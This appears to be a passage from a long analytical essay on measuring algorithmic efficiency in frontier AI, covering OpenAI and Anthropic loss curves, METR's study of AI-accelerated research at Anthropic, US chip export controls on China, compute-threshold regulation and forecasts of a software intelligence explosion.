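In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the break than a lasting acceleration. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. The gap leaves OpenAI time to apply its accumulated research and then use spare compute for one or more larger runs.

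gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true. If it is right, neither of METR's slopes describes OpenAI's underlying progress. Averaging the whole fall from 0.99 to 0.76 over about four years gives 0.06 a year, nearly three times the early rate but well under half the later one. The fall should also slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. A few months of data can't distinguish that from a permanently faster pace.

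gw's explanation also combines two things that productivity accounting tries to separate. The delayed research is an improvement in methods, and the larger runs are an increase in inputs. Both lower the loss, so the graph can't show how much each contributed.

Measurement error could also explain part of the break. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the old tokenizer split some code into 10,000 tokens and the new one split it into 9,000, a loss of 0.90 per token with the old tokenizer would be equivalent to 1.00 with the new one. An uncorrected change would hide progress around 2024 and make the later acceleration look larger, but it wouldn't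 explain the steep fall in 2026.

Another criticism is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. Ivanov's November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, and the models' losses on the three were strongly correlated.

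### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. METR then updated its analysis and, according to Techkoll, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This mildly supports gw, since a company that never stalled would have less of a backlog to release.

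METR warns that the two companies' loss series use different data and are not directly comparable, so subtracting one loss from the other does not measure a lead. Some code is repetitive and easy to predict, so the same model could have a loss of 0.76 on one company's code and 0.90 on another's. OpenAI's models may also have learned the habits of OpenAI's programmers from other files. The yearly falls in loss aren't comparable either, because the effect of extra compute on loss varies from one text to another.

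Even if the companies measured loss on the same test text, the difference in loss would not be an efficiency gap, because the company with the lower loss may have used more compute.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to limit development. Loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index but hardly changed their loss, so a limit on loss would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Developers might also find ways to make their losses artificially high, as Ivanov notes. At the extreme, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could be as capable as any other.

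### What loss misses

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, so a 22-point gain is equivalent to using 29 times as much compute. In Epoch AI's own table, the scores are about 129 and 147, which lowers the figure to 16 times. Productivity accounting that used loss as the measure of output would show almost no difference between the two models.

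The same table puts GPT-4.5 at 138 and GPT-5.5 at 159, another large difference between models with similar losses.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress pretraining loss doesn't capture, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjusting the losses so that they didn't depend on the tokenizer, Ivanov regressed each model's capability index on its release date and the loss of its base model, the version before post-training. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of its progress did not appear in pretraining loss.

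At the same slope as before, a gain of 6.9 points a year is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2.9 each year. That share may be somewhat too high. If measured loss is a noisy indicator of a base model's quality, the regression gives too little weight to loss and credits some of the gain from pretraining to the release date. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

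The reverse problem appears in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the same time. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest an explanation in a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, such as when reasoning at length before answering. Improving that ability raises benchmark scores without changing the loss, and the balance between this kind of progress and reductions in loss has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

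This would explain why scores rose while loss was flat. It would also explain a steady index in 2026, but only if gains from the use of output tokens slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers or compute from one to the other, but it is a convenient coincidence. The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports. Another possibility is that capability indices respond only weakly to the last few hundredths of loss.

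### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

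METR measures output with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

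Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's own measure understated its earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The compute records matter more for productivity accounting than the headline figure. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the current trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Suppose that Anthropic's compute grew fourfold a year throughout, and that AECI also rises 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute would then have added 9 points a year in both periods. The contribution from better methods would have risen from 6 points a year to 20, equivalent to multiplying compute by about 21 each year, up from about 2.6. If compute growth had instead sped up to tenfold a year, compute would account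 for 15 of the 29 points, and better methods would be equivalent to multiplying compute by only 8.6 each year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff reviewed the compute data, so this is better evidence than any outside estimate, but other researchers can't repeat the calculation. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

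dprkay also points out an ambiguity in METR's conclusion about compute. It clearly means that compute did not start to double faster. It may or may not rule out a single large run that produced a jump in capability. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, a model far ahead of the Opus models around it, a smaller change in slope also fitted the data well. Progress after the jump was then 1.63 times as fast as before it. The public data contain too few models to choose confidently between this version and METR's.

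### One speed-up per company

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, offers a different explanation in a response to METR's report. The capability frontier had already sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist argues that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic had a similar twofold speed-up in late 2025. If reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both, Anthropic's acceleration came from a known method that arrived there late.

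Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. The table shows the difference between the first and last models' scores divided by the time between their releases.

| Models compared | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI, o1 to GPT-5 | December 2024 to August 2025 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2025 to July 2026 | 12 |
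| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

The pattern fits nostalgebraist's account. OpenAI's pace rose in 2024 and then stayed nearly constant, while Anthropic's rose about a year later. But these rates depend strongly on the choice of models. If the last comparison ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's later pace falls from 22 points a year to 16. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is more than 6 points wide.

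nostalgebraist's objection concerns the cause of Anthropic's acceleration more than its size. It is also compatible with METR's finding about compute, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. For comparisons between developers, it would mean that OpenAI gained an advantage in post-training in 2024 and that Anthropic took about a year to match it. That is much longer than the two weeks in the rumour about Anthropic copying o1, although reproducing a method is easier than using it at full scale.

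### What a company would have to disclose

Measuring an efficiency gap in pretraining would require only a little more information than OpenAI and Anthropic have already published. Both would need to measure loss on the same text and report the training compute of each run. They would also need to include a smaller run made with the same recipe, because estimating a slope takes at least two runs. In the hypothetical example below, loss is per byte of text, which removes the effect of the tokenizer.

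| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|
| P, small | 4 × 10^25 | 0.530 |
| P, large | 4 × 10^26 | 0.500 |
| Q, small | 10^25 | 0.545 |
| Q, large | 10^26 | 0.515 |

Each developer's loss falls by 0.030 for a tenfold increase in compute. To match P's best loss, Q would have to lower its own by another 0.015, which would take 10^(0.015/0.030), or about 3.2, times its current compute. That comes to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the 4 × 10^26 that P used. Q is therefore about 1.3 times as efficient as P, even though P has the better model and would look ahead if only losses were compared.

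The shared test is the easy part, since Ivanov has already built one for 19 models with up to a trillion parameters. It uses text that appeared after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, so none could have trained on it. Closed developers would have to run such a test themselves or let an evaluator do it.

Compute figures are more sensitive, but the companies probably have the comparisons already. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that the companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish data on it. If they consider the figures too revealing, an evaluator could collect them in confidence and publish only the ratio. METR has already seen Anthropic's compute records under a similar arrangement, so the main new step would be to get the same access at OpenAI.

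This would still measure only pretraining. Comparing o3 with a rival's reasoning model would also require the developers to report how much compute they used for reinforcement learning and the models' scores on the same benchmarks, with the same limit on output tokens.

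## What do the estimates imply for chip export controls?

Export controls reduce the compute a developer can get, and differences in efficiency can enlarge or offset its effect. At published rates of catch-up progress, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's current capability seven months to two years later. Estimates of how much of a compute disadvantage Chinese developers recover through better methods are much less certain, because they don't establish which side is more efficient.

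### What the controls restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly their speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Since 15 January, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has decided case by case whether to license exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. For more powerful chips, and for Chinese companies' operations in other countries, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence.

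Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent these chips in foreign data centres. BIS had held since 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, at about 15,800 TPP each.

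The effect of the controls also depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many of the approved chips arrive. BIS approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to House committee figures reported in CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But in July, Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) that, according to a US official, only a "very small quantity" had reached China.

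Congress may tighten the rules. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a bill that would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeed the H200, for at least 18 months. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed stricter chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), but these are not yet law. BIS already presumes denial for standard Blackwell chips, so a ban would mainly remove its discretion to approve them.

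### From a compute gap to a delay

The accounting takes one multiplication:

gap in effective compute = compute ratio × efficiency gap

Suppose an American developer has ten times the compute of a Chinese one. If their methods are equally efficient, the American developer also has ten times the effective compute. That ratio falls to five if the Chinese developer's methods are twice as efficient, and rises to 20 if the American developer's methods are twice as efficient.

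The January rule partly determines the ratio of American to Chinese compute. For each product that BIS licenses under the rule, American customers will have at least twice as many chips as Chinese customers. The overall ratio could be higher, because Americans can also buy newer chips, or lower, because Chinese developers can use domestic, smuggled or rented chips.

If the follower's compute stays fixed and its methods improve at the rate of catch-up progress, the time it needs to reach the leader's current capability is

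delay in years = log(gap in effective compute)/log(annual factor of catch-up progress)

The table applies this to a tenfold gap. The last column assumes the follower's compute also grows fourfold a year, about the recent pace for notable models.

| Catch-up progress per year | Delay with fixed compute | Delay with compute growing 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
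| 16× | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the rate, so it is less uncertain than the rate itself. The lowest and highest rates differ by a factor of 20, but the delays in the middle column differ by less than a factor of four. Whether the follower can keep adding chips matters more at the lower rates. At 3× a year, a control that stops the follower's compute from growing makes the delay more than twice as long.

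This is a delay in reaching a fixed capability, which the follower will eventually reach unless its compute and methods both stop improving. If both developers' compute and methods grow at the same rates, the follower reaches today's frontier after the delay but is still behind the leader by a factor of ten. Export controls can therefore preserve a lead for as long as the compute ratio lasts, but they can deny any particular capability, such as skill at hacking, only for a time. A government could use that time to patch its software before others have the skill.

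The leader also has some control over how fast others catch up, because some of the catch-up comes from distillation and copying. If American companies stopped offering their best models to the public, catch-up would probably slow, and the same compute gap would lead to a longer delay.

The calculation leaves out what happens after training. A country with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of an equally efficient model, even after catching up in capability. That matters if the value or danger of AI depends on how many copies are working at once.

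### The case that compute decides the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the controls in a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek, arguing that cheaper training doesn't reduce demand for chips because companies spend the savings on more capable models. He also argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the existing trend, and that the most capable future systems would still need millions of chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and so has a commercial interest in the controls, but his central point follows from the accounting, since the gap between the two sides stays the same if both get the same improvement in methods.

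Mertens and colleagues similarly conclude from their regression that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without better access to compute. Their main evidence is that compute accounts for a large share of performance at the frontier, but that evidence comes from a period in which the top model's compute grew about 5,000-fold. Competitors at any one time differ far less in compute, perhaps by a factor of ten, so a several-fold efficiency gap matters much more between them than it did for progress over time.

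In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho doubts that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. Inventing better methods, copying them or training on a rival's outputs helps these developers compete only if it benefits them more than it benefits the leaders.

Copying other developers' methods often fails that test. Copying can be quick, as when a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy too, especially from developers that publish their models, and researchers move between companies in both directions. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which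 suggests that copying hasn't replaced their own research.

Training on a rival's outputs helps the weaker developer more than the stronger one, because the weaker one has more to learn. Ho guesses that this narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. If it saved a factor of 4, the remaining gap would be 2.5×, and with progress of 10× a year the delay would fall from twelve months to about five. The method also has limits, since reasoning across many kinds of task seems to require a developer to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

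Ho therefore expects the gap between the US and China to narrow little over the next two or three years. The argument is persuasive about direction but weaker on size, because it relies on rough estimates of how much distillation saves and on a general view about how ideas spread.

### Can efficiency make up for scarce chips?

Sanderson and colleagues are more sceptical of the controls. They argue that even the strictest controls, fully enforced, would not stifle progress in language models, because some improvements work at any scale. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite restrictions on its hardware.

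This conflicts less with Ho's view than it seems to, because progress can continue under the controls and still arrive later than it would have without them. The compute-dependent methods that Sanderson and colleagues describe also favour the leaders, since a developer limited to smaller runs gains less from them.

A stronger version of the argument is that scarcity itself makes developers more efficient. Ho grants that a shortage of compute pushes developers to try risky ideas that could greatly reduce how much they need, while a company planning an enormous training run may prefer proven methods. DeepSeek's inventions include MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs when answering, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. But DeepSeek published both, so American developers can use them too.

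To offset a compute disadvantage, a follower has to improve its methods faster than the leader does. Suppose chip scarcity raised a Chinese developer's rate of improvement to 4× a year while its American rival stayed at 3×. The Chinese developer's efficiency relative to its rival would grow by a third each year, and it would need eight years to offset a tenfold compute disadvantage. A single breakthrough that it kept secret could offset the disadvantage much sooner.

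The controls might instead slow innovation by depriving researchers of compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the total compute and hardware speed used to develop each one. About half would still have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips.

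Both caps are far stricter than anything export controls have achieved, so Barnett's conclusion that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically seems right for the controls too. However, the share gives every innovation equal weight, regardless of how much compute it saves. If the excluded half contained most of the large gains, the caps would have prevented much more than half of the progress. If instead every innovation contributed equally and the field lost half of them, a rate of 3× a year would fall to √3, or about 1.7×, and the delay from a tenfold gap would double to 4.2 years. A cap on one country would have a smaller effect, because its developers could still copy innovations from abroad.

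Barnett also found that, among innovations that needed significant resources, the amount needed doubled each year. A limit that barely affects research now could therefore restrict it more later.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Epoch AI's capability scores give a measure of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each Chinese model, the table below lists the first American model with at least the same score, the time between the two releases, and the gap in points to the best American model when the Chinese model was released. The last column converts that gap into a compute multiple, at 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

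| Chinese model | Score | First American model at that level | Lag | Points behind the frontier | Equivalent compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 month | 3.0 | 1.6× |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 and o4-mini | 7 months | 4.2 | 1.9× |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months | 7.6 | 3.2× |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 months | 5.2 | 2.2× |

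The scores end in early August 2026, so they omit the newest models from both countries. The 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, so its lag could be anywhere from three to seven months even if the American scores were exact.

Between November and April, China's lag behind the United States fell from seven months to five, while the gap in points nearly doubled. Both could happen because American scores had begun to rise faster, so each month of lag corresponded to more points. Whether China was catching up or falling further behind therefore depends on which measure is used.

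These lags are shorter than a tenfold gap in effective compute would produce. The best American scores have risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a tenfold gap, or 15 points, would produce a lag of about 13 months. Either the leading Chinese developers have more than a tenth of their American competitors' training compute, or they recover part of the difference through efficiency and distillation. The measured lags may also understate the real ones. Ho warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and release dates don't show how long a company has been using a stronger model privately.

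A 2.2-fold gap like Kimi K3's fits several combinations of compute and efficiency. Moonshot, its developer, could have as much compute as the leading American developer and be less than half as efficient, or have a tenth of the compute and be 4.5 times as efficient. The export controls would have no effect on Moonshot's training compute in the first case and a large effect in the second.

The same applies to a lag that stays steady over time. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that it has stayed steady because the overall compute gap has too. But the lag could also have stayed steady if the compute gap widened while Chinese developers learned more from American models, or if it narrowed through rented or smuggled chips while American companies improved their methods faster. Ho's data on training runs show that the compute gap has grown somewhat, but data on total compute are too scarce to show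 which explanation is right. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the capability gap may be widening.

Neither a short lag nor a persistent one among Chinese developers shows whether the export controls work. To judge the controls, a researcher would need to know how far behind these developers would be without them. Chip rules are poor natural experiments for this because they also change the incentive to improve methods.

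### What the error bars allow

The regression by Mertens and colleagues could in principle supply the missing efficiency gap, but the result depends on the study's compute figures for DeepSeek. In the full sample, OpenAI is 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek. If the study overstates the compute of every DeepSeek model 16-fold, as it probably does for V3, DeepSeek would be 3.5 times as efficient as OpenAI.

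With a tenfold compute disadvantage, DeepSeek's gap in effective compute would be 46× using the first figure and 2.9× using the second. With growth of 3× a year, the delay would be 3.5 years using the first figure and 1.0 year using the second. With growth of 10× a year, it would be 20 months and 6 months. Neither range accounts for the very wide statistical error in OpenAI's own estimate.

The estimates cover models only up to March 2025, and they don't support the claim that Chinese methods have cancelled out the effect of the controls or the claim that American methods add to it. It is more defensible to say that having less compute delays a developer, probably by months or a few years for a tenfold cut. The exact delay depends on an efficiency gap that nobody has measured well. Supporters and critics of the controls could both accept this and still disagree about whether the delay justifies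 the controls.

### Rules with a fixed compute threshold

Some proposed rules apply to any training run above a set amount of compute. As methods improve, the compute needed for a given capability eventually falls below that threshold. According to *The Closing Window*, regulators then have to keep lowering the threshold for the data centres they monitor, and dangerous training becomes possible on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer chip were ever enough for such training, this kind of regulation would be close to infeasible.

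How quickly a regulator should lower the threshold depends on the rate of catch-up. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 10^25 in two years if the requirement fell 3× a year, 10^24 at 10×, and 3 × 10^22 at 60×. If a regulator planned for 3× and the true rate was 10×, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years. Planning for 60× would risk setting the threshold too low and covering many training runs that pose little danger.

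The November rule on remote access also has a fixed threshold, but it limits hardware rather than a training run. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H200s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a little over half the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. If catch-up progress has run at 3× a year since R1's release, those chips could now train a model of its quality in about three weeks. This doesn't defeat the rule's purpose, because R1 is more than 20 points behind the American frontier. But Chinese companies will be able to train increasingly capable models just below the limit unless BIS lowers it.

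Limits on individual chips have a different effect over time. If BIS leaves the TPP limit at 21,000 while Nvidia's best chips get faster, the gap between the chips American and Chinese customers can buy will grow, although Chinese developers can partly compensate by using more of the slower chips.

Even a threshold that falls at the right average rate would misclassify many models. Mertens and colleagues find a 41-fold spread in efficiency among major developers' models. With that spread, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a threshold between them would cover only the less efficient model. Regulators could avoid this problem by testing models' capabilities, but they can do so only after training, whereas they can apply a compute threshold before training starts.

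## What do the estimates imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Many forecasters project the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If both keep growing at their old rates, how much of the growth comes from each may hardly affect the forecast. It matters much more if compute growth slows, or if AI systems take over the research that improves efficiency. Current estimates are too uncertain to support a confident forecast in either case.

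### Effective compute in forecasts

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, treats the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The last two terms make up training compute. If training compute grows 4× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 12×.

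Forecasts use different rates of progress. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* starts from efficiency growth of 2.5× a year, the estimate for image recognition, and adjusts it using an internal poll on how much the rate might differ for more advanced AI. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts recent growth in effective compute at about 10× a year. Davidson's model and *GATE* instead calculate efficiency growth from spending on research, so the rate can change during the forecast.

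An error in the growth rate matters most when the target is a fixed amount of effective compute. Reaching a million times today's level takes 5.6 years at 12× a year but 3.7 years at 40×. Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the model moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

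The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, instead sets its target by extrapolating METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) to the point where AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then infers how much effective compute that would take. In 2025, its forecasters used working figures of about 4.5× annual growth in compute and 6.3× in efficiency.

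With this method, an error in the efficiency growth rate changes both the estimated effective compute needed to reach a target and the estimated speed at which effective compute grows. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months and the target is ten doublings away. A forecaster who thinks effective compute grows 12× a year and one who thinks it grows 40× both expect to reach the target in 70 months if the trend continues. Their forecasts differ only if the growth of compute or efficiency changes.

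The project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assumes that efficiency growth has already sped up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's study of Anthropic that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They now expect that AI will surpass a team of the best human researchers at AI research in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

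METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of a twofold acceleration, which on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.7. Applying the same share to METR's range for the overall acceleration, 1.3 to 3, would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. That contribution would be smaller if Anthropic sped up mainly by adopting known reinforcement learning methods late, as nostalgebraist argues. The forecast also changed quickly. According to a preliminary update in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), progress as of July was running at about 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

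### If compute growth slows

Compute cannot keep growing 4× a year indefinitely, because chips, power and money are all limited. If its growth falls to 1.5× a year, the growth of effective compute will depend on where the 3× growth in efficiency came from.

If past efficiency gains came from inventions that work at any scale, and that researchers can find without using more and more compute, efficiency keeps growing 3× a year. With physical compute growing 1.5× a year, effective compute then grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5× a year.

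The other extreme is that all of the efficiency growth came from using existing methods in larger training runs. Efficiency is then proportional to C^k, where C is training compute. Since a fourfold increase in compute raised efficiency threefold, k = ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.79. With compute growing 1.5× a year, efficiency grows only 1.5^0.79 = 1.38×, and effective compute grows about 2.1×.

The table adds a case halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The last column assumes that the time horizon is proportional to a power of effective compute and that it doubled every seven months before the slowdown.

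| Source of past efficiency growth | Growth in effective compute per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions independent of compute | 4.5× | 12 months |
| Half inventions, half scale | 3.1× | 16 months |
| Scale alone | 2.1× | 24 months |

If the 88 percent share that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes applied here, effective compute would grow about 2.3× a year. However, the share could be much lower for recent methods.

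Slower compute growth could also hold back research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. Efficiency then grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. In the example, the logarithmic growth rate of compute falls to 29 percent of its old value, and effective compute again grows 2.1× a year.

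Both explanations are consistent with the same estimate, but they have different implications for how a company should divide its compute between experiments and final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company short of compute could speed up research by moving chips from final runs to experiments. But if efficiency comes from scale, moving those chips would reduce efficiency by making the final runs smaller.

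Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to OpenAI, whose spending plans imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. They project that this slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the projected delay is seven years.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope relating time horizon to compute explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, although the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. This supports a steady relationship between compute and time horizon, but it doesn't test the assumption that experiments limit research, which is behind much of the delay.

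### When AI does the research

Economists also describe research as a kind of production. In a standard model, efficiency A grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·R^λ

R is research effort, λ measures how much additional effort helps, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The returns to research are r = λ/β. Doubling all the research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

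If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them. This assumes that methods that save training compute also reduce the compute needed to run models. Under this assumption, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. With λ = 0.4, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer. An r above 1 produces a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without more chips until it approaches a physical or theoretical limit.

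Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The estimate depends heavily on past efficiency growth, because when research effort grows steadily, efficiency growth settles at r times the growth of research effort:

r = ln(annual growth factor of efficiency)/ln(annual growth factor of research effort)

Suppose research compute grows 3.7× a year and staff 2.3×, roughly OpenAI's pace since late 2022. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, research effort grows about 3.2× a year. The middle column below shows the resulting value of r.

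| Efficiency growth per year | r | r if research compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3× | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50× | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The change from 3× to 10× moves r from just under the threshold to well above it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI says this change should raise estimates of r several-fold. By this formula it raises r by a factor of ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1.

The last column applies if AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the compute for their experiments. Only a third of research effort then grows with efficiency, so the effective value of r is a third as large. That value would exceed 1 only if efficiency had grown more than 30× a year.

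Scale dependence lowers r further. If larger training runs produced half of the past efficiency growth on a logarithmic scale, research produced only the other half, so every value in the table is halved. Because of this effect, Ho thinks an intelligence explosion is less likely than he previously thought, despite the faster measured progress. He doesn't rule one out, because AI researchers might find large improvements that need no additional training compute, perhaps through better data.

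### Can researchers replace compute?

The last column also assumes that researchers can partly make up for scarce compute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and enough additional researchers can compensate for a fixed supply of compute. They are complements if σ is below 1, and compute then eventually limits research no matter how many researchers there are.

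*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The panel has 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. The paper tests how the ratio of research compute to staff changes as compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. A large shift towards compute suggests that companies can easily use it in place of people.

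Two versions of the model give opposite results:

| What researchers need | Estimated σ | Standard error | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Substitutes |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Complements |

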